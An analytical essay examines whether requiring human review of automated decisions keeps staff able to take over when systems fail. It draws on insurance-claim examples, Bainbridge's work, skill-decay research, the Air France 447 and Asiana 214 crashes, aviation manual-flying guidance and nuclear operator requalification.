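# Keeping people reviewing automated decisions so that they can still take over

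## The argument for required review, and what it assumes

Insurers, hospitals, banks and public agencies use software to make or recommend decisions that trained staff once made alone. Laws and company policies often require a person to review the result before it takes effect, an arrangement called "human in the loop". The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a series of American bills with similar provisions, including a 2026 Washington law that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. The person's role varies. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes set-ups in which people take an active part in the system's work from those in which they supervise and step in only when necessary.

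Supporters of required review give several reasons for it. A reviewer may catch the system's mistakes, and someone whose claim the system rejects can complain to a person. Just Tech reports that unions see the requirement as protection against job losses. Supporters also argue that staff who keep reviewing the software's decisions will keep their expertise and can take over when the software is unavailable.

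### Four steps

Spelled out, that last argument runs as follows.

1. Skills that people stop using fade.
2. Reviewing the system's output exercises those skills, and so keeps them.
3. The organisation will need the skills one day, because the system will fail, go offline or disappear.
4. No cheaper way keeps them.

All four assumptions have to hold, and different evidence would count against each. The worry that skills fade would be unfounded if staff who had not decided a case themselves for a year or two did as well with the system switched off as they had before it arrived. Testing whether reviewing preserves skills requires comparing reviewers with colleagues who neither review nor do the work. If both groups' skills decline at the same pace, reviewing does not help preserve them.

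The organisation would not need the skills if it could stop work, wait, or switch to a second system at an acceptable cost. The skills would also help little if the workload had grown so large that even perfectly skilled people could clear only a small fraction of it by hand. And the claim about cost fails if the organisation would be just as well prepared with a few days a year on a simulator, or with a small group of specialists who still do the work by hand.

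Some of the people most worried about skills fading reject the claim that reviewing exercises the skill, which is the assumption I expect most readers to accept without noticing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* starts from the same premise, that practice maintains competence, but reaches nearly the opposite view of review. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may lose the judgement that came from drafting them. It proposes structured practice without the system.

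Staff can also lose the system in two ways. An *outage* is a temporary loss, lasting from minutes to weeks. A *withdrawal* is a lasting removal by the system's owner, its supplier or an authority. Staff can retrain after a withdrawal, but during an outage they have to rely on the skills they already have.

### One claim, handled three ways

Suppose a burst pipe ruins a kitchen floor and the policyholder claims $9,000 from the insurer. The insurer's software deducts for wear and recommends paying $6,200.

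An adjuster who *does the work* never sees that figure. She reads the policy, studies the photographs, prices the repair and arrives at her own sum. An adjuster who *checks with care* sees the $6,200 first, then studies the same photographs to see whether the deduction makes sense. He finds a receipt showing that the floor was a year old, and raises the payment. An adjuster who is *rubber-stamping* approves the system's output without examining the case. He glances at the $6,200, thinks it looks typical and clicks. The insurer's records may look the same in all three cases, with a name, a date and an approval.

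Only the adjuster who does the work has to produce an answer from scratch. Careful checking exercises some of the same abilities, such as reading a policy and noticing what does not fit, but it may not include pricing, and rubber-stamping exercises none of these abilities. The argument for review therefore depends heavily on which of these activities a rule leads to in practice, and any of the three would satisfy a rule that requires only an approval.

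An adjuster who does open the file may still be affected by *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors at a rate of about 55% even though the information that would have exposed the fault was in front of them. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list rubber-stamping, automation bias and "skill fade" as separate ways in which human reviewers fail. The distinction is useful because an adjuster who has kept her skills may still approve claims without proper scrutiny.

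Two workflows try to return some of the hands-on work to the adjuster. Under *independent-first review*, she records her own figure before she sees the software's. Under an *unaided quota*, she must handle a set number or share of real cases without the software.

Whether required review works depends on what one measures. *Unaided performance* is how accurately and how fast a person does the task with the system switched off. *Fallback capacity* is the share of an organisation's normal workload that it could handle, at acceptable quality, without the system. An insurer might employ ten superb adjusters who can each settle 20 claims a day by hand, but if 4,000 claims arrive daily, its fallback capacity is only 5%.

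Loss of skill also takes two forms. *Deskilling* is losing a skill because the work no longer gives practice in it. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes endoscopists who found fewer precancerous growths without AI once they had used it routinely. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because the system did the work from the start. In the same article, Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California at Santa Barbara, observes that AI speeds up senior engineers while younger ones lose the benefit of working beside them. An adjuster who joined last year has no skill to preserve, so review would have to teach one, which is a much stronger claim than that it preserves existing skill.

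### Catching errors today is a separate job

Much of the debate over human review concerns whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes now. If they do, that is a good reason for review, but it is separate from keeping people able to take over, and a reviewer can fail at one while still serving the other.

The number of errors a reviewer corrects doesn't show whether she could take over from the software. An insurance adjuster might work out her own figure for every claim but always adopt the software's answer because she trusts it more than herself. A manager who counted corrections would question why she was needed, yet she would be in practice and could take over immediately. Her colleague might check only for faults he knows the software sometimes makes, such as applying the deductible twice or confusing two policies held by one household. He could catch dozens of these a month and,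 after five years, no longer be able to estimate the cost of replacing a floor.

The rate at which reviewers catch errors is therefore only weak evidence of whether they are ready to take over. The ability to catch errors and the ability to do the job do overlap, since some mistakes are visible only to a person who could have done the job, but the extent of the overlap varies by kind of work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

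The problem is much older than current AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt with industrial plants and, briefly, aircraft cockpits. In Bainbridge's account, designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary mix of the remaining tasks, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Watching an automated process doesn't give operators practice in taking over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that because physical skills deteriorate without use, a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". When the operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the job requires more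 skill and a lighter workload than usual, but the operator has neither.

Bainbridge's account of knowledge applies to office work more easily than her account of manual control. She argued that people recall what they use often, develop working knowledge only by applying it and seeing the results, and retain little from classroom teaching without practice. In 1983 she reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This problem is now called never-skilling. She also noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do.

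Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write a log, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more fundamental problem was that the plant was asking operators to judge whether the computer's decisions were acceptable, when the computer had been installed because it made better decisions than they did.

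So Bainbridge supports the claim that unused skills fade, but gives reasons to doubt that review preserves them. The paper instead proposes a short period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice, and automatic shut-down wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. If that is right, keeping people ready to take over gets more expensive as the software improves.

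Careful checking can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

Bainbridge's paper draws on earlier studies and experience of plants, not on a new experiment, and some of its argument does not transfer to office work. Misjudging an insurance claim does not make it unstable, as misjudging a plant process can, and an adjuster can usually take an hour to think. Bainbridge concluded that people are impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed. An office may therefore manage with less practised staff than a chemical plant could, at least until a backlog puts them under time pressure.

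### How quickly unused skills fade

To measure how much skills fade without use or practice, researchers long relied on a 1998 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Arthur and colleagues. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports its results in detail. Arthur and colleagues drew 189 data points from 53 articles that measured performance before and after a period without use or practice. They expressed the loss in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation takes a person from the middle of the group to roughly its 16th percentile.

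Performance tended to decline more after longer periods of disuse, with a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the gap and the change in performance. People lost practically nothing within a day and about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year (Tatel gives both figures), but the loss did not grow steadily in between.

| Time without use | Average loss, in standard deviations | Data points |
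|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | none | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| Over 365 days | 1.27 | 3 |

The table appears to show people recovering some of their skill during a second month away, probably because each row pools different studies of different tasks. Half the data points come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that people lose skills they don't use, but poor evidence for how much an adjuster would have lost by her second year of clicking.

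Skills faded more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), and accuracy suffered far more than speed (1.02 against 0.33). Skills also faded more on continuous tasks, such as keeping aim on a moving target, than on fixed sequences with a clear end, such as taking a rifle apart (1.04 against 0.71). That last result is shaky. Arthur and colleagues suspected that it arose because most of their continuous tasks were also cognitive, and a later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found greater loss on fixed sequences.

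Deciding a claim is cognitive work that depends on accuracy, so on these results it belongs with the skills that fade fastest. I would not rely heavily on this, because the "cognitive" tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, and 111 of the 178 effects in the breakdown by task came from artificial laboratory exercises. A person who has handled claims for fifteen years is very different from the typical participant. The 1998 data could hardly show whether such long practice protects a skill, since 87% of the studies lacked the information needed to tell how far people had practised beyond basic proficiency.

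*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 effects from 457 reports and found that accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations for each month of disuse. People had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after 13 months. These skills have a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, so the figures are weak evidence about how quickly people get worse at judging a file.

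None of this research tests whether review counts as use. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies without a clear interval of non-use, and a reviewer's case is less clear, because reviewers handle the material every day without doing the whole task. The meta-analyses therefore bear on the first step of the argument but not the second.

In an early experiment that Tatel describes, the psychologist Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. He and other early experimenters found that relearning took less time than learning had. If an automated system is withdrawn, deskilled staff may therefore recover fairly quickly, provided that they once had the skill and are given time to retrain, which they would not have during an outage.

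### What the outages of November 2026 asked of staff

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that several large systems failed within a week in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office tools went down worldwide on 11 November. On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, led to a nationwide halt to departures that lasted more than four hours, the longest in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and the next day Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had systems offline.

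No evidence shows that AI caused these outages or links them to staff who had lost their skills. The government and the companies said they had no sign that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its own. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, attributes them to routine work on live systems: a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test, and a software bug. The closest connection to AI is an indirect one in the NSA's outage, which the director of national intelligence attributed to security patching after AI helped find flaws in the programming language PHP.

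The month as a whole was not unusual either. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports nearly six million complaints from American users in seven days, the highest weekly total in a year, but only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five. Outages happen regularly, which is all the third step of the argument assumes about their frequency.

The harder part of that step is whether an outage calls for the skills that review is supposed to protect. In November, staff mostly stopped, waited or found another channel. The FAA stopped flights "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop* page. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reports that city employees in Austin could not send or receive email, patient care at a Toronto hospital network was unaffected, and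 the UK Supreme Court directed people to its online portal and contact forms. These people had lost a means of communication, but they did not have to make judgements that software had been making for them.

Halting departures is the sort of response Bainbridge recommended for processes that are cheap to shut down, though the four-hour halt disrupted travel across the country. Her example of a process that nobody can simply shut down was an aircraft in flight. Claims handling falls between the two, because an insurer can let files pile up for an afternoon, and probably for a few days, before the delay starts to hurt policyholders.

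According to the ABC News report, Anthropic said that the Microsoft failure had affected some services involving its chatbot Claude. This is closer to the case the argument is about. An insurer that relied on such a service to assess claims could lose it because of a fault at a company it had no contract with, and its adjusters would have to start pricing floors that same day with whatever skill they still had.

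## Airline pilots and manual flying

Few workers have shared their job with an automatic system for as long as airline pilots. The autopilot steers the aircraft and holds its altitude, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and the pilots choose the settings and watch what happens. Automation is in use for 90% of flight time, according to an FAA estimate cited in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a 2016 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. After a failure in the air, pilots may have only seconds to take over.

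Regulators in the United States and Europe have decided that supervising automated systems is not enough to keep pilots in practice at flying manually, even though pilots supervise for hours at a time under strict procedures. Two accidents show what worried them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, and the autopilot and autothrust (Airbus's name for the autothrottle) disconnected. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructs the remaining four and a half minutes of the flight from the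 flight recorders.

The fault also put the flight controls into a mode without the usual protection against a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and no longer produce enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

In this mode the aircraft would have stayed close to level without any push or pull on the stick, so the co-pilot at the controls only had to make moderate corrections to keep the wings level. He and his colleague then had to recognise that they had lost their speed readings and use the procedure for that failure, which gives safe pitch and thrust settings.

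Instead he raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, while moving the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, it was outside the range of speeds and altitudes in which it could fly. The speed display on the left had been wrong for only 29 seconds. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft fell into the sea, killing everyone on board.

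BEA found that neither co-pilot had practised manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure in flight at high altitude. Both had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator during the previous training season, but crews knew the scenario in advance, so it didn't surprise them as a real failure would. Their stall training consisted of one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared the response. This training met the regulations. BEA concluded that manual handling "cannot be improvised" and recommended that the European regulator require regular stall-recovery exercises, including at high altitude.

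Never-skilling fits BEA's findings on the accident better than deskilling does, because the co-pilots had never had the chance to learn to fly by hand near the aircraft's ceiling. Long-haul jobs also provide few opportunities for hand-flying. In the three months before the accident, the co-pilot at the controls had flown 191 hours but made only eight take-offs and seven landings. The other co-pilot had made five take-offs and six landings in 99 hours. An internal Air France safety review had already found that some long-haul pilots had poor piloting abilities.

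Lack of practice was one cause among several. The cockpit displayed no message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director, crossbars that show a pilot where to point the nose, vanished and reappeared several times, and at the critical moment it was indicating a climb. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked the stall warning. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. More practice at hand-flying might well have made the first control inputs gentler, but it is less clear that it would have helped the crew recognise a stall, which pilots almost never meet on an ordinary flight.

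### Asiana 214

The second accident happened in clear daylight on 6 July 2013. An Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco, where the glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent partly by eye.

The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that he had 9,684 flight hours, including 33.5 on the 777 under instruction. He had used the full instrument landing system for every approach on those training flights. The instructor beside him was on his first flight in that role, and a relief first officer watched from the seat behind.

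The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US accident investigators, describes how the crew let the aircraft get too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode that flies towards the altitude the crew has set. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below that, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controls airspeed. The pilot believed that the autothrottle was always working, and none of the three crew members noticed the mode change.

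From that moment he had to control both the angle of descent and the engine power by hand, but he knew this about only one of them. At 500 feet the speed was correct, but the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700, and the engines were still at idle. Under Asiana's rules, the crew should have abandoned the approach. They continued, as crews do in about 97% of unstable approaches, according to industry figures Lacagnina quotes from the investigation. At about 200 feet they realised that they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft no longer had the power to do so. Its tail struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died.

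Investigators linked the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 directly to lack of practice in manual flying. The executive summary of the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) criticises the airline's policy, which emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage manual flight on passenger services. The investigators judged that if the pilot had hand-flown the 777 more in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides for the board's meeting on the crash, describes him as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". Asiana's crews usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet above the ground, and he had never flown a visual approach without a glideslope outside a simulator. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the airline to provide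 more manual flight "both in training and in line operations" (scheduled flights).

Simulator practice was apparently not enough to make Asiana's pilots willing to fly by hand. In the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was 'very stressful' before crash*, an instructor at the airline describes pilots who flew manual approaches well in the simulator but avoided them on real flights because they lacked confidence and feared making mistakes. This is one instructor's account, but a former 777 captain at the airline also told investigators that it was extremely difficult to get pilots to land manually.

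In its formal list of causes for the Asiana 214 crash, the NTSB gives more weight to misunderstanding and poor monitoring than to weak handling. The pilot unintentionally turned off the automatic speed control, and the crew didn't monitor airspeed adequately. Contributing factors include fatigue, and complex automation that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The crash is therefore also a case of failed checking. The first officer in the rear seat called out the excessive rate of descent three times, and the pilots corrected it. But all three had the airspeed in front of them as it fell, and for most of the final descent they assumed the autothrottle was controlling it. The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring partly to "automation reliance", which closely resembles automation bias.

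### What the FAA asks of airlines

American policy on manual flying developed through three documents, the first published six months before the Asiana crash. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page FAA safety alert known as SAFO 13002, responds to an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents that found an increase in manual handling errors. Its explanation, which is close to Bainbridge's, is that continuous use of automatic flight systems does not reinforce a pilot's manual skills and could weaken the ability to recover quickly when the aircraft is in trouble.

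The alert encourages airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand on real flights when the workload is low. Pilots should use the automation when the workload is high or where airspace procedures require an autopilot's precision. The alert suggests practising outside RVSM airspace, the band of cruising altitudes where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation and must hold their height exactly. It also recommends that airlines pay attention to pilots on long flights with extra crew members, who each get less practice because they take turns at the controls.

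Four years later the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (SAFO 17007, 2017) set out in more detail what an airline's policy should contain. It encourages pilots to fly the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides case by case after considering the weather, terrain, time of day, traffic, the crew's experience and physical state, and the aircraft's condition.

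Pilots should also practise with different parts of the automation switched off. A pilot might turn off only the autopilot and steer by hand while the autothrottle controls the speed, or turn off the autothrottle and flight director as well. An insurer could similarly hide the software's recommended payment but leave its price database available, so that adjusters practise judging damage without also having to research the cost of floorboards.

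The FAA advised airlines to avoid two kinds of rule. One is the blanket instruction, such as never flying by hand at night or always doing so in clear daylight, because it takes the decision away from the captain. The other is a quota, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". So the FAA was advising against quotas because there was not enough evidence about how much practice is enough, and was not claiming that pilots could do without practice.

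The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123, 2022) repeats most of this advice as part of wider guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path. Every pilot should know where the aircraft is going and be fully able to fly it there by hand. An airline that insists too much on automation may damage its pilots' manual skills. Each airline should also have a plan for restoring those skills after a pilot's absence.

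The circular treats manual flying as partly mental work, which includes solving problems, assessing the situation and planning a path through the air. It says accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual-flying errors, related to deficient cognitive skills, during abnormal events. It also warns that the exercises pilots must fly by hand are familiar and repetitive, so passing them may not reveal a pilot's underlying skill. BEA had made the same complaint about the Air France crew's training. The circular recommends that airlines add unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without autothrust, flight director or guidance from air traffic control.

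None of the three documents is binding on airlines. The two alerts only make recommendations, and the circular states that it does not have the force of law. Separate US regulations require pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in training, including slow flight, recovery from a stall and flight without reliable airspeed readings. US airlines must therefore train their pilots for the failure that began the Air France accident, but they can decide how much those pilots fly by hand with passengers on board.

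European policy is similar. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), a bulletin from the EU's aviation regulator (SIB 2013-05), reminds national authorities and airlines of the importance of manual flying in recurrent simulator training and, when appropriate, on real flights. Its aim is to balance the use of automation with maintaining manual skill. The bulletin is labelled as information only, and its recommendations are not mandatory. A revised version, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), keeps that label and refers readers to the American circular of 2022. After the Air France accident, BEA had asked for mandatory exercises in stall recovery, a narrower skill than everyday hand-flying.

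### What the inspector general found in 2016

Three years after the first alert, the DOT's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for assessing whether airline pilots monitored automated systems adequately or maintained their manual flying skills, according to the aviation news service AIN (2016). The auditors had interviewed managers at nine airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). The FAA also could not easily determine how often pilots flew by hand. The inspector general recommended that the FAA define measures of monitoring that airlines could use in training and evaluation.

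The FAA had therefore been encouraging a practice without being able to tell how common it was. An estimate that automation is in use 90% of the time is little help in judging how much any one pilot flies manually. A short-haul pilot may land several times in a day, while a long-haul pilot may land twice in a month. One of the Air France co-pilots had made one landing in 30 days, and the other had made two. The FAA can learn from accident reports what went wrong on particular flights, but not how much practice the pilots of uneventful flights were getting.

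*Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) describes a study by Michael Gillen that compared 30 pilots' opinions of their instrument flying with their performance in a simulator. The pilots flew five basic manoeuvres using only the basic instruments, without autothrottle, flight director or moving map. About 75% said they practised such skills often, yet the average grades were significantly below the FAA's standard for airline pilots. The study was small and had no earlier scores for comparison, so it cannot show that the pilots' skills had declined. It does show that a manager who relies on staff to report whether they are still in practice could be badly misled.

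### Which skills fade

Two simulator studies examined which skills pilots lose when they rely on automation. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded the flying, and asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about.

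Werfelman reports that pilots remained good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom used those skills. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. The pilots who did worse on these cognitive tasks tended to be those whose minds wandered more from the flight while the automation was flying. Casner and colleagues concluded that keeping the cognitive skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation.

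This finding agrees with older research on skill decay, in which disuse harmed cognitive skills more than physical ones. It also fits the Air France accident, where the crew had to make only small control movements but the diagnosis was difficult. The result is discouraging for office work, since an adjuster's job consists almost entirely of cognitive tasks, the kind the pilots found harder.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) reached a less reassuring conclusion about manual control in *Flying the Needles*. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach manually, without the flight director's guidance, and measured how far each strayed from the correct path. The four groups were captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots make far fewer landings, so the study largely compared pilots who had a lot of recent practice with pilots who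 had little.

Long-haul pilots flew less precisely, and a pilot's fleet predicted performance better than rank did. Recent practice also mattered more than total flight hours or time since flight school. The general research on skill decay left open whether long experience protects a skill. These results suggest that it protects fine control of an aircraft less than one might hope. They also give reason to worry about pilots like Asiana's trainee captain, who had nearly ten thousand hours but very little recent hand-flying in a large jet.

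The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a pilot may stray further from the ideal path than a colleague and still land safely. Casner and colleagues graded whether pilots could still control the aircraft acceptably. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from the ideal path in a much larger group, so they could detect a loss of precision that would not have earned a failing grade.

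Neither study followed the same pilots over time, so neither measured decline directly. Airlines do not assign pilots to fleets at random, and long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in age or fly aircraft that handle differently. Casner and colleagues had only 16 participants, so the link they found between wandering thoughts and poor performance is suggestive at best. The cause could also run the other way, if pilots with a weaker grasp of navigation find the flight harder to follow and stop paying attention.

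### Hand-flying, monitoring and approval

Supporters of required review can fairly cite aviation for the claim that unused skills fade and that an organisation should do something about it. But aviation regulators ask pilots to practise flying with some or all of the automation switched off, when conditions are easy and a second pilot is watching. They do not suggest that pilots could keep the ability to land by approving the autopilot's landings.

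An insurer that copied this policy would have its adjusters settle some claims on quiet days without seeing the software's figure. It would leave the software on after a hurricane, when thousands of claims arrive at once. Adjusters would choose which claims were suitable, as captains choose when to fly manually. Managers would also occasionally test adjusters on unfamiliar claims, because skill at routine claims might not carry over to difficult ones.

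Pilots also monitor the flight. In its 2022 circular, the FAA makes monitoring a central part of managing the flight and expects the pilot who is not flying to always be ready to intervene. The main purpose of monitoring is to catch errors on the flight in progress, and the FAA also asks airlines to provide for manual practice.

Supporters of review can still reasonably cite the findings of Casner and colleagues in reply. If mental skills fade fastest, and if keeping them depends on staying engaged while the automation flies, then active monitoring may preserve the skills that matter most. A pilot who keeps working out where the aircraft should be in five minutes, and compares the answer with the display, is practising the task that the other pilots failed. An adjuster under independent-first review would be doing much the same. On this view, review can preserve judgement, provided it makes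 the reviewer think through the case.

That is plausible, but it supports only a demanding kind of review. The finding lends little support to reading a finished answer and looking for faults, and none to rubber-stamping, which is like letting one's mind wander while the autopilot flies. It is also doubtful that anyone can sustain the effort. Pilots are selected, trained and regularly tested, and they have an obvious interest in the outcome, yet the minds of some in the simulator still wandered. This evidence also doesn't show that telling pilots to monitor more actively would improve their unaided performance. Testing this would require assigning some pilots to do so and testing them later with the automation off.

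Working unaided on easy cases preserves ordinary skills, but other training has to cover rare emergencies. The Air France aircraft was at 35,000 feet, within the band of altitudes that the FAA steered manual practice away from in its first alert. A crew that followed this advice would have flown more departures and arrivals by hand, but would have needed a simulator to practice for the thin air where this failure occurred. Similarly, an adjuster who settled only simple kitchen claims by hand would not learn how to value a flooded factory.

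Most offices don't need standards as strict as the cockpit's, because office staff usually have longer to take over. But airlines don't have the insurer's problem of keeping enough staff to do the work when automation fails, because two pilots fly only one aircraft at a time, with or without the autopilot.

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, as the FAA noted in 2022, and they may soon lose some of their regular practice at take-offs. In October 2026, the FAA proposed conditions for certifying an automated take-off system on the Embraer E195-E2, a regional jet (Daleo, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, 2026). The system raises the nose and controls the initial climb without pilot input, which the existing certification rules did not anticipate. The FAA has not yet certified it. If it does, airlines that want their pilots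 to keep practising take-offs will have to ask them to leave the system off on some flights, as they already do with the autopilot.

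## Nuclear control rooms and simulator training

Nuclear operators cannot cause a coolant leak in a working reactor to practise the response, the way an airline captain can practise landing by hand in good weather. Most operators will never face a serious leak at work, but any who do must respond correctly the first time. American rules therefore require operators to rehearse such failures, largely on simulators, and to pass a test every year.

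Nuclear control room operators are the clearest example of how people can keep a skill they almost never use in their daily work. Their example is also relevant to the fourth step of the argument for review, that there is no cheaper way to keep skills.

### What operators must do to keep their licences

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run American reactors as well as the reactors themselves. Its requalification rule, 10 CFR 55.59, requires every operator to complete a training programme that lasts at most 24 months and is promptly followed by the next one. Operators must also pass a comprehensive written examination, which tests their knowledge, including of emergency procedures, and an annual operating test, in which they show that they can carry out the necessary actions.

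The rule lists 27 plant events and control tasks to practise. Operators must practise twelve of them every year, including start-up, manual control of the steam generators, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They must practise the other fifteen every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators may use a simulator for anything they do not perform at the plant. A plant can replace the list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job, if the NRC approves.

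The plant must offer accelerated retraining to any operator whose test results clearly show the need. If an operator fails, the NRC may require them to complete further training and provide evidence of success before returning to licensed duties. Licences expire after six years, and operators who have not passed their tests cannot renew them.

To stay active, operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the real control room each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they resume their duties. The annual test is compulsory however many shifts an operator works.

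Under one provision, a senior operator receives credit for an exercise by directing a colleague who works the controls. This gives some support to the view that reviewing decisions keeps people able to take over. But the senior operator has to decide what to do as the event unfolds, which is much closer to doing the work than reading a finished answer is.

### How examiners build and score a scenario

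A simulator test is a set of scenarios, each made up of events (Cowdrey, 2017, *Operating Test Changes*). A crew might begin at steady power, lose an instrument, then lose the water supply to the steam generators, and finally have to deal with a leak. Older NRC guidance on requalification examinations calls for scenarios that average 50 minutes in real time and require the crew to use the emergency procedures, the plant's formal operating limits and the emergency plan.

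The simulator test focuses on actions that are urgent or depend on teamwork. Another older NRC document describes a format in which examiners also walk operators through important plant systems and give them an open-book written exam.

Scoring centres on *critical tasks*, the actions that matter most to safety. Under older NRC guidance, the regulator's and the plant's evaluators assess these tasks independently, and rate the crew on the competencies the tasks require. The plant also grades each operator individually. The current licensing examination standards, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021), added instructions on critical tasks and on how to treat serious mistakes.

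Because the examiners choose the faults, they know what has gone wrong and can work out the correct response in advance. A manager reviewing an adjuster's approvals usually has no correct answer to compare them with. If the adjuster and the software agree on $6,200, the manager may be unable to tell whether both are wrong.

### What fidelity means

A simulator's *fidelity* is how closely it matches the real plant. The requalification rule requires its instruments and controls to be laid out much like the plant's. The simulator rule, 10 CFR 55.46 (*Simulation facilities*), requires it to respond to the operator's actions as the plant would, both in normal operation and in accidents. The plant's owner must keep testing the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies. Running scenarios in real time also reproduces some of the time pressure.

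If an accident has never happened at a plant, experts have no real event there to compare with the simulation. In its guidance, the NRC therefore expects them to confirm that the main readings moved in the right direction and that the simulator neither missed an expected alarm nor produced a false one.

NRC staff (1999) argued that trainees could replace some live experience with training on a simulator that faithfully copies their own plant's controls. The NRC's final rule (2001) allowed this for licence applicants. Simulators can therefore help prevent never-skilling as well as deskilling.

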